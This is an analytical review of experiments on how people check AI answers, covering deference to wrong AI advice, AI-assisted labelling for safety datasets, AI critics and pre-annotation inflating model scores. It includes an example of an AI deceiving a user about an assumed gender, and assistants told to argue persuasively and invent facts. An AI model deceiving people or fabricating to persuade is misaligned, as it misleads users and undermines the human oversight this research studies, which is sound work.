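People who don't know enough to judge an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that measured how often people did so. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants could see an AI's answers.

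In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. It made little difference whether participants had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically.

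Accuracy fell so far because Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. Leading models they tried were often right on all but the hardest question, so the drop is weak evidence of how accurate people are when they use AI in general. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who expects an AI to be good at film trivia has a reason to accept its answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people overestimate an unfamiliar AI than that they would follow one they knew to be bad.

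In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of these rules at every question, paid participants without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, losing an average of half a cent per question. Paid participants with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, losing an average of six cents per question. The money had some effect, and larger sums might have more. Among participants with AI, those who were paid consulted it on 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who were not, and got 16% right, compared with 11%.

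### Whether people learn that an assistant is unreliable

Participants in these experiments had little time to become familiar with the AI. Someone who repeatedly works with a bad assistant might learn to check it more closely or to ignore it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers afterwards. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer each time. On the first four questions, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants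 learned the correct answer after each question, and others never did.

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, and the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The third had 420 students, and the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer, instead of a conversation. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

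| Form of advice and fifth question | Feedback after each question | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Conversation, participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Conversation, participant confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, participant confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, participant confidently right | Yes | 25% | 6% |
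| One-line hint, participant confidently right | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference in any of these conditions. Participants who had just heard four wrong answers in a row were as easy to persuade as those who had heard four right ones. With feedback, participants became more sceptical, but 61% of the unsure participants still adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

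Participants without feedback still noticed some of the errors. When the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. In the second experiment, participants also rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one. Yet rejecting some of the assistant's claims did not make them rely on it less later, possibly because a person who disagrees with an assistant and never learns who was right has only their own opinion as evidence against it. People who review AI output at work often don't learn who was right either.

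The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues involved 386 people recruited online, some of them as advisers, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of participants adopted an AI adviser's answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser's. Even after the AI had been right on the first four questions, participants were not significantly more likely to adopt its answer on the fifth than they had been on the first. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see evidence of errors.

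These figures probably overstate how persuasive ordinary AI output is. Jones and colleagues told the assistants to win the argument and allowed them to invent facts, whereas most AI drafts merely contain mistakes. The questions were also hard. Before the conversations, participants got only about half right, which is no better than guessing.

### Reviewers who resist, overcorrect or catch most errors

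The one-line hints were much less persuasive than the conversations. Without feedback, more than 80% of participants kept their right answer when a hint contradicted it. They were just as unmoved by correct hints, so this does not show that they were good at detecting wrong ones. Over the first four questions, when a hint disagreed with them, they accepted 32% of the wrong hints and 25% of the correct ones, keeping their own wrong answers when they rejected a correct hint. In the terms used for reviewers, their undercorrection rate was fairly low but their overcorrection rate was very high.

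Even participants who had seen feedback confirming that every earlier hint was right accepted only 28% of the correct hints that contradicted their own answers on the fourth question.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment also shows why the rejection rates for both wrong and right answers matter. Its control group, which had no time limit, rejected 25.4% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 19.7% of its right ones. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would conclude that these participants caught a quarter of the errors, but they were only slightly more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

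In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, most participants who received feedback resisted an assistant that had given four wrong answers. On the fifth question, 79% of those who had conversations with it and 94% of those who saw only hints kept their own right answer. But they may not have judged the assistant's fifth answer on its merits. When an assistant is always wrong about two-choice questions, people can find the correct answer by picking the other one. That rule doesn't work with an assistant that is wrong one time in ten.

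Reviewers can catch most errors when the errors are common and easy to see. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, although this finding does not come from an experiment with planted errors. At such a high error rate, a reviewer expects to find errors, and a misheard word often makes no sense in context. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially difficult to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Two of the four faulty drafts in the physicians' simulation had omissions of this kind, as they did not raise a possible emergency.

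### Lack of effort and lack of knowledge

Some reviewers miss an error because they never look for it. Others look but do not know enough to recognise it, and a third group sees that the output conflicts with what they know but defers to the AI anyway. More time or a reward for accuracy may help the first group, while the second needs training, better sources or a more expert colleague. A detection rate alone can't separate these cases, but several of the experiments can partly do so.

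Goulas and colleagues gave every teacher the necessary knowledge, in a list of right and wrong answers, and assigned the labels at random. Ignorance of the subject therefore can't explain why the teachers tolerated harsh marks more when they came from an AI. But a teacher who left the mark at 5 may have skipped the list, or may have read it and deferred to the AI.

Jones and colleagues instead measured what each person believed before the AI advised them. In the third experiment, participants had answered the fifth question correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, 48% of those who talked to an always-wrong assistant still gave up that answer. Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge on these questions, so this result does not show that they knew the truth and deferred. Participants' average confidence was also 87% on the first four questions, half of which they had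 got wrong. Some of the confident right answers must therefore have rested on bad reasoning, which a fluent argument could easily overturn.

A comparison group without AI shows how many people could have answered correctly on their own, though not which ones. In the film experiments, the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% means that participants with access to AI gave about two-thirds fewer correct answers than they would have without it, a drop that lack of knowledge cannot explain. On most of the other questions, participants would not have known the answer anyway, and their mistake was to accept the AI's answer instead of declining to answer.

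Rewards can also help show whether people lack effort or knowledge, because money can increase effort within minutes but cannot supply missing knowledge. Without a chatbot, the participants whom Shaw and Nave paid and gave feedback solved 64.2% of the problems, against 42.4% in the control group. Much of the control group's failure was therefore probably due to a lack of effort, even with no AI involved. Part of the improvement may have come from the feedback, which could have taught participants to distrust their first answer. In two of the three film experiments that offered money, payment did not change the accuracy of people without AI, and in the third it raised accuracy by only about six points. These results are consistent with a lack of knowledge, because trying harder seldom helps someone recall a detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Among people with access to AI, payment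 raised accuracy by five to seven points in all three experiments, so some of their errors had come from accepting the AI's answers too readily.

Shaw and Nave also sorted the cases in which participants consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, participants adopted the answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1%. The last group did not surrender to the chatbot but could not solve the problem. The first group is harder to interpret because it includes people who worked through the problem themselves and made the same tempting mistake. With a limit of 30 seconds per problem, the share who rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one dropped to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and were still wrong rose to 13.8%. Time pressure made people worse at correcting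 the chatbot's errors even when they rejected its answer.

The physicians' simulation does not establish why they missed errors in the drafts. Primary care physicians are normally expected to recognise ketoacidosis in a child, so missing it suggests inattention or deference to the draft. Missing the outdated vaccination advice is harder to interpret, because some physicians may have believed it themselves. Asking the same physicians the clinical questions without showing them a draft would help distinguish these explanations.

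Most of these experiments also differ from office review in that participants had no source to check. Jones and colleagues told people not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the AI's answers elsewhere. Their results reflect judgement from memory, which is closer to editing a translation without the original than to close review.

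A more direct test would give reviewers AI drafts with planted errors, along with the sources, and record which sources each reviewer opened. Reviewers who never opened the relevant source did not look. The experimenter could then show the others who missed the error the passage and its source side by side and tell them that something was wrong. Those who then found the error had the knowledge to catch it but had overlooked it or deferred to the draft. Those who still could not find it probably lacked that knowledge, and more review time would be unlikely to help them.

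## Experiments in which reviewers get help from AI

A common way to help tired or hurried reviewers is to give them an AI assistant. The assistant might suggest answers, break a task into parts or point out possible mistakes, but a person still makes the final decision. People and AI systems often get different things wrong, so each could in principle correct the other. Researchers call this complementarity.

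Overall accuracy is a poor test of help from AI, because a reviewer can improve on an AI's answers only where they are wrong. The most important measure is how often the reviewer is right on those items. A reviewer who copied every answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI but would correct none of its errors. Help that makes reviewers agree with the AI more often can leave overall accuracy unchanged, or even improve it, while they correct fewer of the AI's errors.

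In the largest of these experiments, unaided participants answered the questions without seeing the AI's answers. Their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong therefore measures how well people answer on their own, not how often someone reviewing a draft would catch its errors.

### A small change in the average

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in the summer of 2026. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety, chosen because both people and models get many of them wrong. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, and for others, whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people answered each item unaided, three with one form of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

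In the first form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

The groups' overall accuracy was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's candidates and 11.5 points with Gemini's subtasks. The table converts these percentages into correct human answers per 1,000 items.

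| Items | Number | Correct unaided | Correct with that model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All (candidate answers) | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| All (subtasks) | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With candidate answers, people corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors, a 44% drop, but gave 48 more correct answers on items where Sonnet was already right, so the average hardly changed. The subtasks improved the average, but people made about 39% fewer corrections.

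The lost corrections limit what any combination of human and AI can achieve. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answers and the unaided group's would be right whenever either was, and would score 78.0%. With the assisted group, it would score only about 72%. The real rules that Shi and colleagues tested, which mostly compared how confident the human and the AI were, did much worse. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using the more accurate source.

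In the household robot items, where lost corrections can affect safety, unaided groups misjudged 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for groups given candidate answers and 15.1% for groups given subtasks. Groups with help did better on safe plans, as one would expect if help made them more willing to approve.

All these comparisons between conditions are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that people were assigned at random, so those who had help may have differed from those who did not. This matters most for the robot plans, where the unaided judgements came from only 11 people. If those 11 were unusually cautious, help would look more harmful than it was. The overall fall in corrections is based on many more raters and appears with both forms of help, so it is harder to explain by differences between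 the groups.

The results are also harder to interpret because "wrong" refers to the answer each model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when acting as assistants. On one of these, a set of factual questions called FACTS, candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that drop may be due to poor advice rather than too much trust in good advice.

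### What people did with the suggestions

Shi and colleagues tried to discourage deference by showing the candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but this did not help much. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on items about which of two replies a user preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would have done better. People without help may also have found these items misleading, but they did not see a written rationale for the wrong answer.

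In one example, a user asked which statement matched "my demographic trend" for eating disorders. The AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male, and then told them it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's first candidate described the AI's reply as truthful, while its second noted the earlier assumption. Two of the three raters who saw both candidates chose the wrong one. Shi and colleagues selected this case from those where help had the largest effect, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

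The subtasks were meant to direct human effort to the parts the AI was unsure of. On the largest dataset, which covers cultural knowledge, the AI pre-filled 96% of the subtasks and left none for the person to answer in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed the AI's judgements instead of supplying missing ones. Subtasks can also make one opinion look like several. In a comparison of two replies to a worried user, Gemini pre-filled subtasks that favoured one reply for its empathy and then for its overall quality. All three raters who had this help chose that reply, while all three unaided raters chose the other, which the original user preferred.

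Earlier in 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) tested similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on items the model got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. When the two gains are weighted by number of items, about two-thirds of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions.

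Unlike the later experiment, this one found no fall in accuracy where the AI was wrong. This may be because Xu and colleagues picked the items on which the model was least sure. Unaided people also did badly on these items, so there were fewer correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. The later experiment randomised the order, but this could not prevent the bias in any individual rater.

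Xu and colleagues also tried splitting tasks into subtasks. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but produced no correct answers on the deception items. The model's subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could complete every subtask correctly and still miss the problem.

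### Research that starts from the AI's answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) at Modulo Research tested whether reviewers who consult outside sources escape these effects. The participants, 106 British freelancers, answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they gave their initial confidence, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

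After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. In the comparison group, the research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer. Yet their final accuracy was 74%, no better than accepting the AI's answer every time.

Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Several took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the AI. One wrote of finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. This inference is reasonable if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, which may not be true when a layperson has 20 minutes to understand a rule of evidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information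 that fits what one already believes. Lack of expertise could produce much the same result, and the experiment does not fully separate the two.

About half of the participants also received six AI-generated questions to guide their research. These made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. For the items the AI had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first of two waves, participants with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. The second wave showed no such difference, but it was smaller and its participants earned $15 for each correct answer, so the reason for the change is unclear.

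The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes ten more people who researched the same questions without AI. They averaged 73% accuracy, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, and they were not randomly assigned. Still, the result raises the possibility that seeing the AI's answer did little to help people in the main experiment.

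Earlier work had been more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They suggest that many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on everything else. That strategy improves the score as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves little checking of the model's claims. The difference could also arise because people ask more about harder questions.

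### Teams looking for errors in published research

The experiments so far mostly used laypeople and short questions. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, June 2026), instead studied researchers doing a full day's work in their own field. The 288 researchers, randomly assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce results from leading social science journals, find errors in the original code and propose further checks.

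Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams 37%. AI-assisted teams did about as well as teams without AI on most measures, but they found significantly fewer major coding errors. Deer, a co-author, puts the difference in the earlier working paper at 0.7 major errors per team.

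Random assignment makes this better evidence that the assistance itself caused the difference, although it does not explain how. According to *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, the 2025 working paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, each team had seven hours, and AI-assisted teams could choose not to use ChatGPT. Teams that used it may have spent time writing prompts instead of reading the code, or stopped looking for errors early because its answers reassured them. Reproducing a result mainly requires running the authors' code, whereas finding an error requires someone to doubt it, so a team could reproduce the result even if its review of the code became more superficial.

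The teams worked between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models. A newer assistant would probably find more errors by itself, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the people using it would also find more of the errors it missed.

### Where help raised accuracy

AI help did greatly improve accuracy on some tasks. On a dataset of 120 items about bias and fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources, both forms of help that Shi and colleagues tested raised human accuracy by more than 30 points. On the 58 items held back for testing, unaided groups scored 37.9%, Sonnet alone 84.5% and Gemini alone 72.4%. With Sonnet's candidates, groups scored 69.0%, and with Gemini's subtasks, 72.4%.

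Help therefore brought people up to Gemini's level but left them well below Sonnet's. They would have done as well or better by copying the model's answers. The help is useful if a person has to make the decision and would otherwise make it badly, but this result does not show that the person is catching the AI's mistakes. The unaided figures also come from only 13 raters.

Results from older systems also suggest that the relative skill of the person and the AI matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but usually did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Assistance may help experts with a fallible tool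 more than novices with a good one, although novices are more likely to want it.

### Assistants that criticise

An AI critic points out specific flaws in an output instead of proposing an answer. For example, it might flag a figure in a brief as not matching the filing. The reviewer then knows where to look, but still has to check whether the criticism is right.

The evidence for AI critics is mixed. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved individual people's performance, but the people using it did no better as a team than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems, including problems they could solve themselves. AI critics may therefore miss the errors that reviewers most need help finding.

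A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a critic flags a share *c* of the errors, and the reviewer finds a share *s*₁ of the flagged ones and *s*₀ of the rest. The detection rate is then

*s* = *cs*₁ + (1 − *c*)*s*₀

In an invented example, a reviewer finds 40% of errors unaided. With an AI critic, the same reviewer confirms 90% of the errors the critic flags but, trusting the critic, finds only 10% of the others. If the critic flags 60% of errors, the reviewer detects 58% overall. If it flags 30%, the reviewer detects 34%, which is worse than working alone. The critic helps only if it flags more than 37.5% of errors. The calculation ignores false alarms, but it shows why a test of a critic should separately measure how often reviewers find the errors the critic misses.

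Reading arguments for both sides may protect reviewers from following a mistaken view. In another Modulo Research experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, and half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who had read them were more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs further testing.

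Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Reviewers who see only the evidence have to form their own judgement because they have no AI conclusion to agree with. The raters in the newer experiments saw answers or pre-filled subtasks, so those experiments provide little evidence about this kind of assistance.

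### What shared mistakes do to models

Developers use judgements like these to train and test AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They also use human judgements to filter training data, evaluate models and catch harmful behaviour. In each case, the human is supposed to supply information that the model lacks.

Collecting many ratings partly cancels out raters' random mistakes, but not the mistakes they share with the model. Three raters who have all read the same mistaken rationale may agree on the wrong label, and training then rewards the model for an error it already tended to make. Adding more raters who use the same assistant would make the developer more confident in the label without making it more accurate.

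In the data from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items and the unaided groups on 37.5%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of items. Both were wrong on 22%, presumably in part because some items are hard for everyone. When the groups were given Sonnet's candidates, this overlap rose to about 28%. On binary questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so a developer who looked for errors by comparing the groups' answers with Sonnet's would miss these.

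A second AI model is not a full substitute for independent people. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.41 between either model's errors and those of the unaided groups. On seven of the eight datasets, the groups corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A developer who chose raters or assistants by average accuracy alone could therefore get labels that are more accurate on average but correct fewer of the model's mistakes. To detect this, the developer would need some unaided judgements of the same items, and reliable answers to compare them with.

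## Experiments on annotators who review AI-suggested labels

Unaided human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so teams that build datasets use pre-annotation to avoid much of the work. A team writes a codebook that defines each label, then prompts a model to label every item according to it. The team loads the model's labels into the annotation software, either as a note next to each item or as options already selected. An annotator reads the item and accepts, removes or adds labels. Often several annotators review each item, and the team keeps the labels that a majority chose as the reference labels. Researchers may also count these labels to see how often something occurs in the data.

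Pre-annotation can speed up work on languages with few annotators, which is why *Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, 2025) studied it for the grammatical labelling of an Alsatian dialect. It may also save money. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of labelling topics by hand at about $48 per document for each analyst. A model cost at most 0.4 cents per 100 tokens (word fragments), or eight cents for a 2,000-token document. This comparison leaves out the time an annotator needs to check the suggestions.

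### Labels with a right answer

Beck and colleagues chose a task in which each item had one right answer. Participants checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the correct figures, and the rules for choosing them appeared at the bottom of every screen. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were. They modelled these errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

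Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers varied three conditions with two settings each and randomly assigned participants to one of the eight combinations. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

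Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell and so belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% when finding the error required understanding the rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. A reviewer can find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the right cell, but a figure that breaks a rule may match the cell that looks right.

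The 31% seems to come from a single table, from the airline JetBlue, so it is a poor estimate for rule-based errors in general. On a table from BlackBerry, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's suggestion, even though it was correct. Recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Too much trust in the AI cannot explain why people rejected a correct suggestion, so lack of knowledge was probably the main problem on that table, and perhaps on JetBlue's too.

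A reviewer's overall detection rate therefore depends on which errors the AI makes. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors visible on the page and 31% of those that depend on the rules. If four-fifths of the AI's errors are visible, the reviewer catches about 70% of all errors. If a better model makes fewer visible errors, so that four-fifths of its errors depend on the rules, the same reviewer catches only about 41%.

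### Effort, attitudes and time

Participants who had to type the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. They may have been avoiding the extra work, or some of them may have looked for the correct figure, found that it was the one suggested, and changed their minds. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

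Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so this is weak evidence against paying for accuracy. The result for the first three suggestions resembles what Jones and colleagues found when participants got no feedback, since people were not told which of their early answers were right.

People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. At least a week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes an earlier version of the study and gives the full regression. The coefficients imply that people in the reference group, who were sceptical of AI, accepted 32% of wrong suggestions and rejected 37% of right ones, while otherwise similar people with more favourable attitudes accepted 39% of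 wrong suggestions and rejected 35% of right ones.

Scepticism helped partly because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. By the formula for remaining errors, sceptics with these rates would be more accurate only if more than about a quarter of suggestions were wrong. The threshold is imprecise because only three tables measured overcorrection, and one of them was BlackBerry's. Still, choosing sceptical reviewers might not improve the labels if the AI is usually right. In the dissertation's regression, the coefficients for time on the task and for one ethnic group are larger than the coefficient for attitudes, although Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors.

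The same regression helps explain why slower participants could be more accurate even though time had almost no overall correlation with accuracy. The table converts the regression's coefficients into percentages for the reference group.

| Time on the task | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 32% | 37% | 65% |
| Second quarter | 21% | 39% | 71% |
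| Third quarter | 19% | 41% | 72% |
| Slowest quarter | 20% | 41% | 71% |

Nearly all the improvement comes between the fastest quarter and the next, so there is no reason here to prefer the slowest reviewers to those of average speed. A correlation can miss an improvement that soon levels off, because it measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Some of the slowest participants may also have left a screen open while doing something else. Nobody assigned people to work fast or slowly, so the fastest group may have been less careful or less able to begin with.

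Beck and colleagues published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. Its abstract gives the same number of participants and the same findings on typed corrections, attitudes, the bonus and the first three suggestions. The percentages here come from the 2025 preprint and the dissertation.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it measures how many errors reviewers missed, but not how many they would have made if they had extracted the figures themselves.

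### Labels without a single right answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested pre-annotation on labels that are matters of interpretation, and included a comparison group without suggestions. The paper reports 410 annotators, although the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

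Each annotator worked in only one of four conditions. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For the fourth group, the software had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
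|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, for the highlighted labels. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, a majority of the five annotators chose 65% of Llama's labels, and all five chose 30%.

Majority voting can turn a moderate influence on each person into a large effect on the result. If each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label that GPT-4 chose, at least three will choose it about 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. The individual probabilities are invented, but the resulting majority rates are close to the observed ones. The calculation underestimates how often all five agree, because real excerpts vary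 in how clearly they fit a label.

Teams often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the codebook is clear and the labels are reliable. But if all five annotators saw the same suggestion, they may agree only because they accepted it. A team that reports just the final level of agreement could then present that agreement as an improvement in its labels.

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with listed ones. People who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. These people reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Annotators in every condition failed about 12% of the questions that tested their understanding. Schroeder and colleagues had chosen these questions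 because almost all earlier annotators had agreed on the answers, so the results show that people paid basic attention, but not that they checked the harder labels carefully.

### How the model's score rises

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to score the model, as a developer might. They used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

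F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 1 when the two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a model cannot get a high score by doing well on only one of them. A model that applied a label to every excerpt would have perfect recall, but its F1 would be low if the label was rare.

GPT-4's answers had an average F1 of 0.47 across the 20 labels when scored against labels from annotators who had seen no suggestions. The same answers had an F1 of 0.79 when scored against labels from annotators who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions.

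An invented example with one label shows how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4 applies the label to 20 excerpts. Unaided annotators apply it to 10, of which 7 are among GPT-4's 20. GPT-4's precision is 7/20 and its recall is 7/10, which gives an F1 of 0.47. A new group of annotators, who see GPT-4's suggestions, label the same 10 excerpts and also accept 8 more of the suggestions. The reference labels now include 18 excerpts, and GPT-4 matches 15 of them. Its precision rises to 15/20 and its recall to 15/18, which gives an F1 of 0.79.

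| | Unaided annotators | Annotators who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts GPT-4 labelled | 20 | 20 |
| Excerpts in the reference labels | 10 | 18 |
| Excerpts in both | 7 | 15 |
| Precision | 35% | 75% |
| Recall | 70% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The eight accepted suggestions count as errors against the first reference but as correct against the second. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the reference came from people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions. A team that pre-annotates with one model and then compares several models on the resulting labels will tend to favour the one that made the suggestions.

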